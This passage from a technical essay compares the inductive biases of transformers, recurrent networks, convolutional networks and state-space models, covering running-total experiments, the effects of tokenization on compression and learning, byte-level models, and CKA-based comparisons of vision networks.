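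The convolutional network may have chosen the fifth symbol because it had a separate learned embedding for each position, which let it find that symbol without working out the string's structure. The transformer's position embeddings came from a fixed formula. Kharitonov and Chaabouni didn't swap the two schemes, so their results don't separate the effect of convolution from that of the position embeddings.

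### Size, dropout and more examples

These networks were very small, and larger ones might not share their preferences. Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the number of layers, the width of the layers and the size of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each symbol), and counted only three reversals of preference in 136 settings.

One of these reversals supports the objection. With embeddings of 256 numbers instead of 16, the transformer needed 70.8 nats for tripling and 107.5 for single output, so all four networks now favoured tripling. But the same change strengthened the transformer's bias toward memorising over counting, with 0.00 nats for memorising and 338.9 for counting. Adding layers didn't make the transformer or the convolutional network count either. Both still memorised with three layers, and with ten they often failed to learn even the training example. With ten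 layers, the LSTM without attention counted perfectly in only 6% of runs, so depth weakened its bias toward counting without producing that bias in any other network.

The training procedure mattered more for the LSTM. All the figures in the table are from training with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each step to discourage memorising. When trained without dropout, the LSTM without attention needed 16.5 nats for memorising forty b's and 56.2 for counting. The convolutional network and the transformer memorised with or without dropout. The LSTM's tendency to count therefore depends on dropout as well as on its architecture.

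Adding examples helped some architectures much more than others. In a version of the composition task with a thousand symbols, the convolutional network's code for the remaining answers shrank almost to nothing after 20 examples with "thrice". The LSTM without attention needed more than 600. The transformer, now with two layers, improved only slightly even with almost all the examples. On SCAN, a larger benchmark in which networks translate commands into sequences of actions, every architecture had a shorter code for the compositional rule than for memorising (7,300 nats against 23,700 for the transformer). Yet the transformer and the LSTMs got almost none of the new commands exactly right, while the best convolutional network got 36%.

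*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (Chang and Bisk, 2024) later reported a similar split in counting. Traditional recurrent networks easily counted beyond the range they trained on, while transformers depended on their position embeddings to do so. Most modern recurrent designs did worse than the traditional ones, so a recurrent state alone isn't enough to count this well.

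Some advantages fade with training. Older state-space models, whose update doesn't depend on the input, amplify certain frequencies in a sequence even before training. Chen and Chen (2025), in *Aligning Inductive Bias for Data-Efficient Generalization in State Space Models*, chose the starting weights so that these frequencies matched the task. This helped most when labelled examples were scarce, but it didn't necessarily give higher accuracy after long training.

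### Keeping a running total

A system that follows a chess game or executes a program has to update a state as each move or instruction arrives. In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) studied a minimal version of this task, in which a network adds up numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by m. For the sequence 3, 4, 1 and m = 5, the running totals are 3, 2 and 3.

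They searched for the smallest training set that let each network learn the task reliably. The test sequences were new but had the same range of lengths as the training sequences, so failures couldn't be due to unfamiliar lengths. The transformer had six layers and the LSTM had one. The table shows how many training sequences each network needed for m = 5 and lengths up to 20.

| What the network learns to output | Transformer | LSTM |
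|---|---|---|
| The final total only | not learned | not learned |
| All running totals, after the whole sequence | 1,700 | 68,100 |
| Each running total, as soon as its number arrives | 2,000,000 | 80 |

The last two rows contain the same numbers and totals in a different order. The LSTM needs 40 times as many sequences as the transformer when the totals come at the end, but the transformer needs 25,000 times as many as the LSTM when the totals are interleaved.

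This reversal follows from how the networks work. When the totals come at the end, the transformer can compute each one from the total it has just written and the next number, which it can look up. When it must output each total immediately, it doesn't read its earlier outputs, so it has to combine all the numbers so far within its six layers. The LSTM can output each total immediately by updating its state, but to output them all at the end, it must store the whole sequence in a state of fixed size.

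With only the final total to learn from, transformers failed even for m = 2 once lengths reached 20, where the LSTM needed 64 examples. Step-by-step reasoning therefore helps transformers a great deal, as defenders of the architecture point out, but it doesn't make them learn in the same way as the LSTM. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested this by comparing one network trained on all lengths from 2 to 10 with nine networks trained on one length each. They divided the total number of examples the nine networks needed by the number the single network needed. If examples of one length help with the others, this ratio should be above 1.

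The transformer did best with the running totals at the end, where the ratio was 0.28, meaning that nine separate transformers together needed only 28% as many examples as a single transformer that handled every length. The ratio for the LSTM was well above 1 when it learned from interleaved totals or from the final total alone, and about 1 when the totals came at the end. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that transformers learn largely separate solutions for each length, while recurrent networks reuse one update. They infer this from the amount of data needed, not from inspecting the weights, but a further test is consistent with it. On sequences twice as long as any in training, with m = 5, the LSTM trained on interleaved totals was always right, and the transformer did hardly better than guessing in any format.

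The researchers did over 200,000 training runs, with several controls. Transformers with two layers showed similar trends to those with six. Variants modelled on Llama 3 and Pythia, two families of language models, had similarly low ratios. So did transformers trained to track a series of rearrangements of five objects, where order matters. The largest training sets had about 16 million sequences, and even with that much data the networks didn't learn many of the harder settings. All of these networks were small, so a much larger transformer might share more between lengths.

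The experiments also included two kinds of state-space model. One lets each input transform the whole state through a full matrix of weights, and it needed only 10 sequences in the setting where the LSTM needed 80. Mamba, whose updates are more restricted, shared far less between lengths than the LSTM or the first state-space model, and was only slightly better than the transformer in two of the three formats. The important difference is therefore what a single update can do to the state.

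### What a trained network assumes about a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested networks that already predicted their sequences well. In the simplest case, each sequence recorded the moves of a walker who could step left, step right or stay put on a line of five positions. All the networks learned to predict only legal moves, which requires at least detecting when the walker is at either end.

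Vafa and colleagues then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences. They repeated this with 100 random labellings and examined how each network labelled new sequences. A network that uses the walker's position should give the same label to any two sequences that end at the same place, and be able to give different labels to sequences that end at different places. The scores below run from 0 for an uninformative network to 1 for a perfect one.

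| Network | Treats the same position alike | Tells positions apart |
|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

The transformer had the lowest score in both columns, even though it had twelve layers and the LSTM had only two. All the networks did better when the line had fewer positions. The ranking was different when the sequences were games of Othello and the state was the board. On that task, the transformer was best at treating identical boards alike, scoring 0.70, while the simple recurrent network was best at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.80.

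No architecture did well on Othello overall, and all of them tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same next moves. This shared fault probably comes from the training task, since distinguishing such boards does little to help a network predict the immediate next move. Features shared by several architectures therefore may not reflect the full structure of the data.

In the same paper, a transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict planets' positions almost perfectly in simulated solar systems. The researchers then trained it to predict the force on each planet and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search found a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each of five sets of solar systems. The same search found Newton's law from the predictions of a simpler model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.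 Vafa and colleagues trained no other architecture on the orbits, so we can't tell whether attention was responsible, and an LSTM might well have failed in the same way.

### Artificial languages and shuffled sentences

Although the architectures have mostly differed so far, they share at least one strong preference. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) altered sentences much as the earlier experiments altered photographs. In the most severe version, they chose a random word order for each sentence length and applied it to every sentence of that length. Other versions reversed each sentence or shuffled words only within short windows. These changes are all reversible and preserve sentence length, so the average uncertainty about the next word, given all the words before it, stays the same.

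Reordering the words does change how uncertain the next word is when only the last few words are known. With three words of context, reversing the sentences raised this local uncertainty by 2%, and the most severe shuffle raised it by 58%. Someya and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the original text and 123 altered versions, each with about 200,000 sentences. For both architectures, local uncertainty accounted for about 92% of the variation in the networks' losses.

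The result is surprising for the transformer, because attention can reach a distant word as directly as a neighbouring one. However, the network still has to learn from examples which distant word matters. Shuffling the photographs didn't affect the fully connected network, but both sequence learners tested on the shuffled sentences are sensitive to order. Their agreement here could therefore reflect a shared bias as much as a property of English.

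To check that the pattern wasn't peculiar to English, Someya and colleagues also generated 225 artificial languages from random finite-state automata. Each automaton has a fixed number of states, and at each step it emits a symbol and moves to another state with set probabilities. Both architectures again had more trouble with languages whose symbols were harder to predict from nearby ones. But the single-layer LSTM came closer to the true probabilities than the four-layer transformer in every group of languages. This makes sense because an LSTM can imitate an automaton by tracking the automaton's state with its own.

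Other artificial languages suit transformers better. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), each sequence comes from a random process in which the next symbol depends on either the last symbol or the last three, and the network must infer which from the sequence. A three-symbol rule can reproduce any one-symbol process, but it has many more probabilities to estimate, so the simpler rule predicts better when it is sufficient. Transformers learned to choose the right rule, while LSTMs had to be much larger to do so consistently. Attention can probably collect the earlier occurrences of a context and compare what followed them, while an LSTM has to keep all those counts in its state.

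### Language models with billions of weights

Most of these tests used small networks and artificial data. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) examines whether the same differences appear in language models trained on ordinary text and code. It compares three models with a billion weights each, trained on matched data: a transformer, a recurrent network without attention, and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

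Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent network had almost the same average loss. Li and Merrill separated the tokens by type and found two differences that cancelled out in the total code length. The recurrent network was better at predicting nouns, verbs and other content words that didn't complete a repeated phrase. On tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, it was 0.10 to 0.20 nats worse per token, which adds 100,000 to 200,000 nats to its code for every million such tokens.

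These differences match the ones in the small experiments. A network can predict repeated text by looking back at what came earlier, which attention does directly, whereas predicting the next noun well often depends on tracking who has done what so far. The categories are rough, though, and a noun can be hard to predict for many reasons unrelated to tracking a state.

A hybrid can do both, which is the best reason to expect the differences to matter less in future. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves, under standard but unproved assumptions about computation, that hybrids can express tasks that neither pure transformers nor pure modern linear recurrent networks can. One such task is to follow a series of swaps between variables and then use the final value of one variable to look up an entry in a list. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) reports that hybrids trained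 in the usual way outperform both pure types on such tasks, including on sequences longer than those in training.

But a hybrid is also a description language, in which some patterns have shorter descriptions than others. Li and Merrill also compared a hybrid and a transformer from the same family, each with seven billion weights and closely matched training. The hybrid predicted content words better by 0.038 nats per token and function words such as "the" and "of" by 0.024, but its advantage almost vanished on long repeated phrases. In a controlled test, the models had to close a bracket or tag that had opened between 32 and 1,024 tokens earlier. The transformer did better at every distance, even though the hybrid contains attention layers that can find the opening bracket.

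## How the tokenizer changes what a language model can compress

Comparing language models token by token, as Li and Merrill did, only works if the models split text into the same tokens. Two networks with the same architecture, training procedure and training text can receive quite different sequences if their tokenizers differ. Developers usually build the tokenizer separately and finalize it before training the network, so it is part of the network's description language.

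### Byte-pair encoding

Most tokenizers are based on byte-pair encoding (BPE), which Philip Gage published in 1994 as a method of data compression. The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes. It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces every occurrence of the pair with it. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a preset size. The table shows three merges on "banana bandana", with an underscore for the space.

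| Merge | Text after the merge | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | b a n a n a _ b a n d a n a | 14 |
| a + n (4 occurrences) | b an an a _ b an d an a | 10 |
| b + an (2 occurrences) | ban an a _ ban d an a | 8 |
| an + a (2 occurrences) | ban ana _ ban d ana | 6 |

The tokenizer then applies this fixed list of merges, in the same order, to new text. "Cabana" becomes c, a, ban, a. The last two merges were tied. If the tie had gone the other way, the sample would still have become the same six tokens, but "cabana" would have become c, a, b, ana.

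BPE therefore compresses text with a dictionary fixed in advance. Each merge is stored as two earlier tokens of 15 bits each, so a dictionary of 32,000 tokens takes less than a million bits. With the dictionary, the original text can be recovered exactly from its tokens. Tokenizing a large collection of text therefore hardly changes its Kolmogorov complexity, just as shuffling the pixels hardly changed that of the photographs.

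The tokenizer changes which units are neighbours, how many there are and which of them repeat. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) gives an example sentence in which "elephants" occurs three times. A standard tokenizer cuts the word into "elephant" and "s" every time. An experimental tokenizer that ends each token after a set amount of information cuts it into "ele", "pha", "nts" the first time, "eleph", "ants" the second time and "e", "lep", "hant", "s" the third time. Ignoring the spaces, punctuation and neighbouring letters in these tokens, none of the nine pieces repeats.

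The tokenizer also determines which digits of a number are grouped together, which affects how models learn arithmetic. Fesharaki, Rami and Tchamkerten (2026), in *Effective Context in Transformers*, use the digits 0101110100 and a vocabulary of 0, 1, 01 and 010. Always taking the longest match gives six tokens: 010, 1, 1, 1, 010, 0. Cutting the same digits into pairs gives five: 01, 01, 11, 01, 00. The longest repeated token is then 01 instead of 010, and the third digit shares a token with the fourth instead of with the first two.

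### Comparing losses per byte

Training loss is usually averaged over tokens, so it isn't comparable between tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer cuts 1,000 bytes of text into 250 tokens and its model needs 3.6 bits for each, while another cuts the same text into 200 tokens and its model needs 4.25 bits for each. The second model has the higher loss per token, but it needs 850 bits for the whole text, while the first needs 900. Dividing by the number of bytes gives 0.85 bits per byte for the second model and 0.90 for the first. As *Objective vs. Search* (2026) points out, the number of bytes is a property of the text, while per-token measures penalise tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

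Adding up the bits for each token slightly overstates how many bits the text needs under the model, because several token sequences can spell the same text. If the tokenizer splits "banana" into "ban" and "ana", the model still gives some probability to the sequence "b", "an", "ana". The word's probability is the sum over all the token sequences that spell it.

Bits per byte measures the compression from the tokenizer and the network together. An untrained network gives every token roughly the same probability, so it uses about 8 bits per byte if the tokens are bytes. With the 32,000-token vocabulary in *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text*, each token takes about 15 bits but covers 4.28 bytes on average. That comes to about 3.5 bits per byte, so the tokenizer removes more than half the bits before the network is trained.

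Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, made this calculation for BPE vocabularies of many sizes. Untrained networks did best with vocabularies of about 24,000 tokens on English web text, 117,000 on Russian and only 504 on Hindi. Schaeffer and Koyejo also prove that no measure can have three properties at once: only the true probabilities get the best score, identical predictions get identical scores, and all untrained networks get the same score. Bits per byte lacks the third property. This is not a defect when measuring how briefly a whole system describes a text, because the tokenizer's head start does shorten the description.

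However, a shorter code doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 tokenizers, all with the same network design and training documents. A strongly negative correlation between bits per byte and benchmark score would mean that shorter codes go with better scores, but the correlation was +0.02 on a grammar test and −0.30 on mathematics problems. Noise in the scores weakens any correlation, although the least noisy test had the weakest correlation.

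### A pattern that transformers found only in tokens

The tokenizer can also determine whether a network learns a pattern at all. Rajaraman, Jiao and Ramchandran (2024), in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs*, trained transformers on random sequences of 0s and 1s in which each symbol had an 80% chance of differing from the one two places earlier. This is a second-order Markov source, meaning that only the last two symbols help to predict the next. A predictor that uses the rule needs 0.72 bits per symbol, while one that uses only the symbols' frequencies needs a full bit, because 0 and 1 are equally common.

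The transformers trained on raw symbols stayed at a loss of one bit per symbol, and changing the number of layers, the width or the number of attention heads didn't help. With a BPE dictionary of just ten tokens, the loss came close to the optimum, even in networks with up to 70 times fewer weights.

The networks trained on tokens hardly used the context either. When Rajaraman and colleagues inspected one with a 20-token dictionary, it predicted nearly the same token probabilities at almost every position. Token frequencies are enough to compress the sequence because the pattern is now inside the tokens. Suppose a simple tokenizer cuts the sequence into blocks of eight symbols. The first two symbols of a block still take 1 bit each, because the network ignores the previous block. The other six take 0.72 bits each, because blocks that follow the rule are more frequent. The total is 6.33 bits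 per block, or 0.79 per symbol.

Longer blocks come closer to the optimum, but each extra symbol doubles the number of possible blocks. BPE can use a much smaller dictionary because it only adds sequences that occur often. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that, for a modified version of BPE with a large enough dictionary, a model that uses only token frequencies comes within roughly a factor of two of the optimum. But the dictionary depends on its training sample. They construct a plausible sample from a similar source that happens not to contain 0000 or 1111. These runs are common in new text from that source, and BPE has to encode them partly as single symbols.

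Transformers can represent the rule, so their failure on raw symbols is a failure of training. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers with one attention head each are enough to predict Markov sources of any order from the statistics of the current sequence. *Attention with Markov* (2024) reports that transformers did learn higher-order sources when they could only attend to a short window. *Transformers on Markov Data* (Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues, 2024) found that three-layer networks with one head per layer learned sources of up to order eight from raw symbols if trained for long enough. Those sources had randomly drawn probabilities, so the result doesn't directly overturn the earlier finding of failure, but it does suggest that transformers can learn many such patterns without tokens, though slowly.

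If a network's context is limited, using smaller units can raise the lowest loss it can reach. Suppose the symbols a, b, c and d become 00, 01, 10 and 11, and a network has to predict each bit from the last three. After 101, the next bit could begin a new symbol or complete one that started with 1. The best prediction may differ between these cases, but the network can't tell them apart. Fesharaki and colleagues prove that splitting symbols into smaller units never lowers the best achievable loss and can raise it, even if the window covers the same stretch of the original sequence. Grouping symbols into tokens can have the opposite effect. On a binary source where the last twelve symbols matter, a transformer needed a much shorter window to reach the optimum when it read tokens instead of single symbols.

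### What tokenizing does to the statistics of text

Erdogan, Gorle and colleagues (2026) measured how tokenizing changes the predictability of real text in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on LLM Tokenizers*. They trained tokenizers with a fixed vocabulary of 16,000 tokens on samples of a thousand to a hundred million characters, then applied them to ten million characters of new English text. As BPE's training sample grew, the entropy of single tokens rose from about 7 to 10.5 bits, so a network that knew only the token frequencies would need more bits per token. The uncertainty about a token given the previous three or four fell from about 1 bit to nearly zero.

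They conclude that the tokenizer absorbs most of the local structure. The fall in uncertainty to nearly zero is weak evidence for this, because they counted sequences and calculated the uncertainty on the same text. With thousands of different tokens, most sequences of five occur only once in a text of this size, and a sequence that occurs once looks perfectly predictable. Longer tokens make repetitions even rarer. A language model can't predict English with almost no loss from four tokens of context.

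A better test in the same paper used ordinary file compressors. Gzip needed 3.07 bits per character for raw English text, but 2.44 for the same text encoded as BPE tokens. Two stronger compressors, lzma and zstd, improved by 16% and 11%. The tokens contain no new information about the text, so the gain must come from the dictionary, which holds sequences that gzip would otherwise have to find.

The gain also depends on how well the dictionary fits the text. Erdogan and colleagues found that training a tokenizer on more English didn't consistently improve its compression of Turkish or computer code. For Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, most of OpenAI's GPT tokenizers produce several times as many tokens per character as a multilingual tokenizer does, though the newest one tested comes much closer.

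### Learning from compressed text

If tokens help by compressing text, stronger compression might help more. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* tested this with arithmetic coding, which encodes a whole text as one long number, using probabilities from a language model with three million weights. The researchers split the number's bits into tokens of 8 or 16 bits and trained new transformers to predict them. The table gives the results in bits per byte of the original text.

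| Form of the text | All tokens equally likely | Token frequencies only | Largest trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tokens | 3.50 | 2.44 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic coding with the small model | 1.46 | 1.46 | about 1.46 |
| Arithmetic coding with byte frequencies | 4.62 | 4.62 | about 4.62 |
| Arithmetic coding restarted every 16 bits | 3.01 | 2.98 | 0.94 |

The networks learned nothing useful from either kind of continuous arithmetic coding, even with two billion weights. They still predicted at chance when a fixed table of how often each byte occurs in English replaced the small model, so they couldn't follow the coding procedure even when they didn't have to imitate the small model's probabilities. In a separate test, a transformer that received both the compressed and the original text did no better at restoring the original than one that never saw the compressed version.

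The byte-frequency version is similar to the shuffled photographs, but the effect is much stronger. Its table has 256 entries of 14 bits, so a decoder needs about 3,600 bits plus a short program, whatever the length of the text, and the Kolmogorov complexity of the collection hardly changes. Yet the trained network's code is more than five times as long as the code for the same kind of text in standard tokens.

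Restarting the coder solves most of the problem. The coder encodes as many characters as fit into 16 bits, outputs those bits, and starts again with no memory of what came before. If each 16-bit window is one token, that token always stands for the same characters, whereas with continuous coding its meaning depends on all the text before it. With 64-bit windows cut into eight tokens, the network learned the first tokens of each window first and had trouble beyond about 32 bits.

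Even when the coder restarted regularly, the standard tokens gave a shorter code than the more compressed text. The restarted coder splits "elephants" differently each time the word appears, and the researchers suspect that such unstable pieces make words harder to learn. A tokenizer therefore has to leave some regularities in a form the network can use.

### Whether a string is a single token

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the probability a trained model gives a string such as "hello" changes when the vocabulary contains it as one token instead of splitting it into two. BPE adds tokens in order and stops at an arbitrary point, so strings just before and just after that point are very similar, apart from whether they have their own token. The paper compares these strings because BPE selects frequent ones, which would make a comparison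 of all strings inside the vocabulary with all those outside misleading.

In a transformer with 57 million weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, strings just inside the vocabulary had an average log-probability of −7.72 nats, and strings just outside had −10.60. Having its own token therefore raised a string's log-probability by 2.88 nats, which made it about 17 times as likely. In models with 340 and 850 million weights, the effect was around 1 nat, or a factor of 2.7. It was smaller with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens and about the same with 128,000.

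The effect dropped sharply early in training and then slowly grew, even though Lesci and colleagues prove that a model with perfect predictions would show no effect. It didn't shrink during training in the larger models either. All the models were small by current standards, and the estimate applies only to strings near the cut-off. The estimate is also not a saving per token in the total code length, because any probability that one string gains must come from others.

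The tokenizer may also influence what researchers find inside a network. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied how the components of a small transformer respond to different tokens, and found a distinct structure for counting spaces. They attribute its importance partly to their tokenizer, which has only 5,000 tokens and leaves many spaces as separate tokens. The overall organisation was very similar in four networks with different random starts, but all four used that tokenizer, so the similarity could reflect the tokenizer they shared.

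### Removing the tokenizer after training

One reply to these results is that the tokenizer's influence can be removed. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) shows that any tokenized model has a statistically equivalent counterpart that predicts bytes. The probability that a text begins with "ban" is the sum of the probabilities of every token sequence that spells those letters, including those whose last token runs past them. Dividing the sum for "bana" by the sum for "ban" gives the probability that the next byte is "a". Models with different tokenizers can then predict the same units.

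Because the two versions are equivalent, the conversion preserves all of the tokenizer's effects on the model's probabilities. A string that is 17 times less likely because it has no token of its own is just as unlikely after the conversion. Trained models can often interpret a word correctly when it is split into unusual pieces, such as single letters, but this doesn't show that they would have learned the same patterns from those pieces.

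*Bolmo* (2025) retrains existing models to work on bytes, which takes little additional training. The resulting models are better at tasks that involve individual characters and remain competitive on standard tests. But they start from weights learned from tokens, so their success doesn't show that training on bytes alone would have produced the same knowledge.

### Models that read bytes

Other models read bytes from the start. The main difficulty is that a byte-level model has to process about four times as many positions, since a typical token covers about four bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer, H-Net and ByteFlow reduce this number by learning how to group the bytes. In the Byte Latent Transformer, a small network first combines bytes into chunks of varying length, a large network processes the chunks, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. A separate model sets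 the chunk boundaries based on how uncertain the next byte is. In tests with up to 8 billion weights, the Byte Latent Transformer could match tokenized models.

*Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested byte-level transformers with no built-in chunking stage. They had a lower loss per byte than transformers with the same number of weights that read ordinary tokens, but the token models were always better when both used the same amount of computation. Running a token model's layers four times closed most of the gap at equal size, so the byte models' advantage comes largely from the extra computation that longer sequences bring. The byte models were still far better at manipulating the letters of words. At a billion weights, they got 99.6% correct, compared with 76.4% for the token models.

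BPE tokens also gave better compression than groups of bytes in a closely matched comparison with nearly equal computation. In *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, Maliyawala and Lisal (2026) trained two networks with about 350 million weights on the same ten billion bytes in the same order. One processed BPE tokens and the other processed groups of four bytes. The BPE model reached 0.916 bits per byte and the byte model 0.963. The gap had more than halved since the first two billion bytes, so more training might have narrowed it further. The byte model scored higher on a test of character manipulation, while the BPE model recalled more facts. Each model was trained only once, and the comparison used a single small vocabulary.

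The result for computer code also depended on how Maliyawala and Lisal tested the models. When both saw the same preceding text, the BPE model needed 0.600 bits per byte and the byte model 0.656. When the BPE model was tested on longer passages than it had trained on, it needed 0.843, which would have made the byte model look clearly better.

To find out why tokens help, Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026), in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*, added their effects one at a time to a byte-level model with 1.7 billion weights. Letting the model process four times as much text for the same computation helped a great deal, and so did marking where tokens begin, even when the marks were available only during training. Adding as many weights as a token vocabulary needs helped only slightly. Tokens therefore help by providing useful information about where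 to divide the text, as well as by increasing speed.

Developers often call byte-level models "tokenizer-free". Gigant and colleagues consider this wrong because most of these models read UTF-8, the usual way of writing characters as bytes. UTF-8 uses one byte for an English letter and three for most Hindi or Chinese characters, so a byte-level model needs three steps for each of those characters. A byte-level model still has a description language with a fixed vocabulary, but the vocabulary is smaller and less specialised than that of other tokenizers.

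A byte-level model can also develop larger units during training. When Wang and colleagues had one copy English words written without spaces, attention in its middle layers concentrated near the ends of the words. Without retraining the model, they then made 7 of its 28 layers work with averages over stretches of about four bytes. Its performance stayed close to normal, while the same change seriously harmed a token model. BPE also produces many word-like units, although it only counts pairs, and this similarity is some evidence that the units reflect the structure of English. The evidence is weaker because the byte model did not start with only single bytes. Its designers had built in a mechanism for learning representations of short groups of bytes, and for the first 30% of training it read averages over four bytes.

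## Convolutional networks and vision transformers compared from the inside

Convolutional networks and vision transformers may learn similar things from photographs, much as a byte-level language model and BPE can arrive at similar word-like units by different routes. Researchers test this by comparing the networks' activations. For each image, a layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which together are called the layer's representation of that image. We can't compare two networks' lists number by number, because the lists usually differ in length and no unit in one network has a fixed counterpart in the other. Most methods therefore give both networks the same images and compare which images get similar representations in each.

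### CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap

The most common score is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Suppose each row of a table X holds one network's activations for one image, after subtracting each column's average, and Y holds the other network's activations for the same images. Multiplying X by its own transpose gives a square table K = XXᵀ, with one number for every pair of images that says how similar their activations are. L = YYᵀ does the same for the other network. Then

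CKA = tr(KL) / √(tr(KK) × tr(LL)),

where tr(KL) is the sum of each entry of K times the matching entry of L. The score is 1 if K and L are proportional, and 0 if every unit in one network is uncorrelated with every unit in the other.

Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the closest images. If N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the k images closest to image i in the two networks, the overlap for n images is

(1/n) × Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

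The two scores can disagree completely. Take three networks whose representation of an image is a single number:

| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cat 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Dog 1 | 3 | 1 | 23 |
| Dog 2 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Car 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Car 2 | 21 | 23 | 1 |
| Truck 1 | 23 | 21 | 20 |
| Truck 2 | 24 | 24 | 21 |

Network B keeps animals far from vehicles, as A does, but puts each cat next to a dog and each car next to a truck. Network C keeps A's pairs but moves the cats next to the cars and the dogs next to the trucks. With one unit per network, CKA is the squared correlation, which is 0.98 for A and B and almost exactly 0 for A and C. The overlap for k = 1 is 0 for A and B and 1 for A and C. Unrelated networks would have an average overlap of k/(n − 1), or 1/7 here.

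CKA mostly reflects the large distances between images, so a change in fine detail hardly affects it. Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores everything beyond the k closest images. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, point out that CKA stays the same if we rotate a network's activations or multiply them all by one number. So does the overlap if we use Euclidean distance, and reordering the units changes neither score. Neither score measures code length, since two networks can arrange images the same way after learning from very different numbers of examples.

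### Layers of a ResNet and a vision transformer

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) used CKA to compare the representations in all pairs of layers in several ResNets and vision transformers, most of them trained on 300 million images. In the transformers, representations were similar from bottom to top. The ResNets' layers fell into stages, with much less similarity between low and high layers. The lower half of a ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of a transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's remaining layers had no close match in the ResNet, probably because they mainly process an extra token that collects information for the final classification.

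Attention explains part of the difference. Even in a transformer's lowest layers, some attention heads attend mostly to nearby patches and others attend across the whole image, whereas a ResNet's early filters cover only nearby pixels. When Raghu and colleagues separated the heads of the first block, the most local heads produced the output most similar to the ResNet's lower layers. The similarity fell steadily as the researchers included heads that attended to more distant patches. The transformer had learned features close to a convolutional network's early ones, along with others that a small filter can't compute.

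The vision transformer needed a lot of data to learn to attend locally in its lower layers. Large transformers trained only on ImageNet, a much smaller dataset, didn't learn to do this and were much less accurate. This fits Bornschein and colleagues' finding that a vision transformer needed more bits than convolutional networks to learn ImageNet's labels. Some of those extra bits probably went into learning which parts of an image to combine, something a convolutional network doesn't have to learn.

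The transformers' layers are uniform for a different reason. Both types of network have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, but these have much more influence in the transformers. Raghu and colleagues trained transformers without skip connections in one block. The layers before that block then had little similarity to those after it, and removing the connections from a middle block reduced performance by 4%. An architectural difference between two networks can therefore come from parts other than attention and convolution.

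### Separating architecture from training

*The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026) concludes that architectural family is the main predictor of how similar two networks are. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the transformers formed a tight cluster under CKA and a related geometric measure. The convolutional networks formed a looser one, and similarity between the clusters was low.

But all the convolutional networks were versions of only two designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Some were trained on ImageNet, some on CIFAR-10, and some had random weights. Four of the six transformers differed from them in both training data and objective. DINOv2 was trained on images without labels, and CLIP, BLIP and LLaVA on images paired with text. The low similarity between ResNet-50 and DINOv2 could therefore be due to architecture, data or objective. The transformers resembled one another despite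 differences in training, which is some evidence that architecture matters, but the comparison can't show how much.

Sirikova and Chan also deleted each network's smallest weights and compared the pruned network with the original. CKA often stayed above 0.8 after they removed 40% of the weights, but accuracy fell much more steeply, especially in the small vision transformers. Networks with a high CKA score can evidently behave very differently.

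In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) compared 35 networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs. Some were trained with labels, and others were self-supervised, meaning they learned without labels, for example by matching altered copies of a photograph. After combining seven similarity measures into one, the researchers found that label-trained convolutional networks and label-trained vision transformers formed separate clusters. Self-supervised ResNets, however, were closer to self-supervised transformers than to label-trained ResNets, so the training objective mattered more than the architecture in this comparison.

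How clearly convolutional networks and transformers separate depends on the similarity measure. A close relative of CKA, used alone, roughly separated the two. Wu and colleagues quantified the separation between families of networks by taking the average similarity within a family, subtracting the average between families, and dividing by the typical spread. The result was 3.91 for CKA but only 2.09 for a measure that allows any linear map from one network's activations to the other's. So the families differ more in how they arrange images than in what a linear map can recover from them. This may mean that they extract much the same information, or only that a flexible map can find agreement where a stricter measure doesn't. *Measuring the Measures* (2025), an earlier paper on the same networks, concedes that it judged a measure by whether it separates the families, although different families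 might really have converged.

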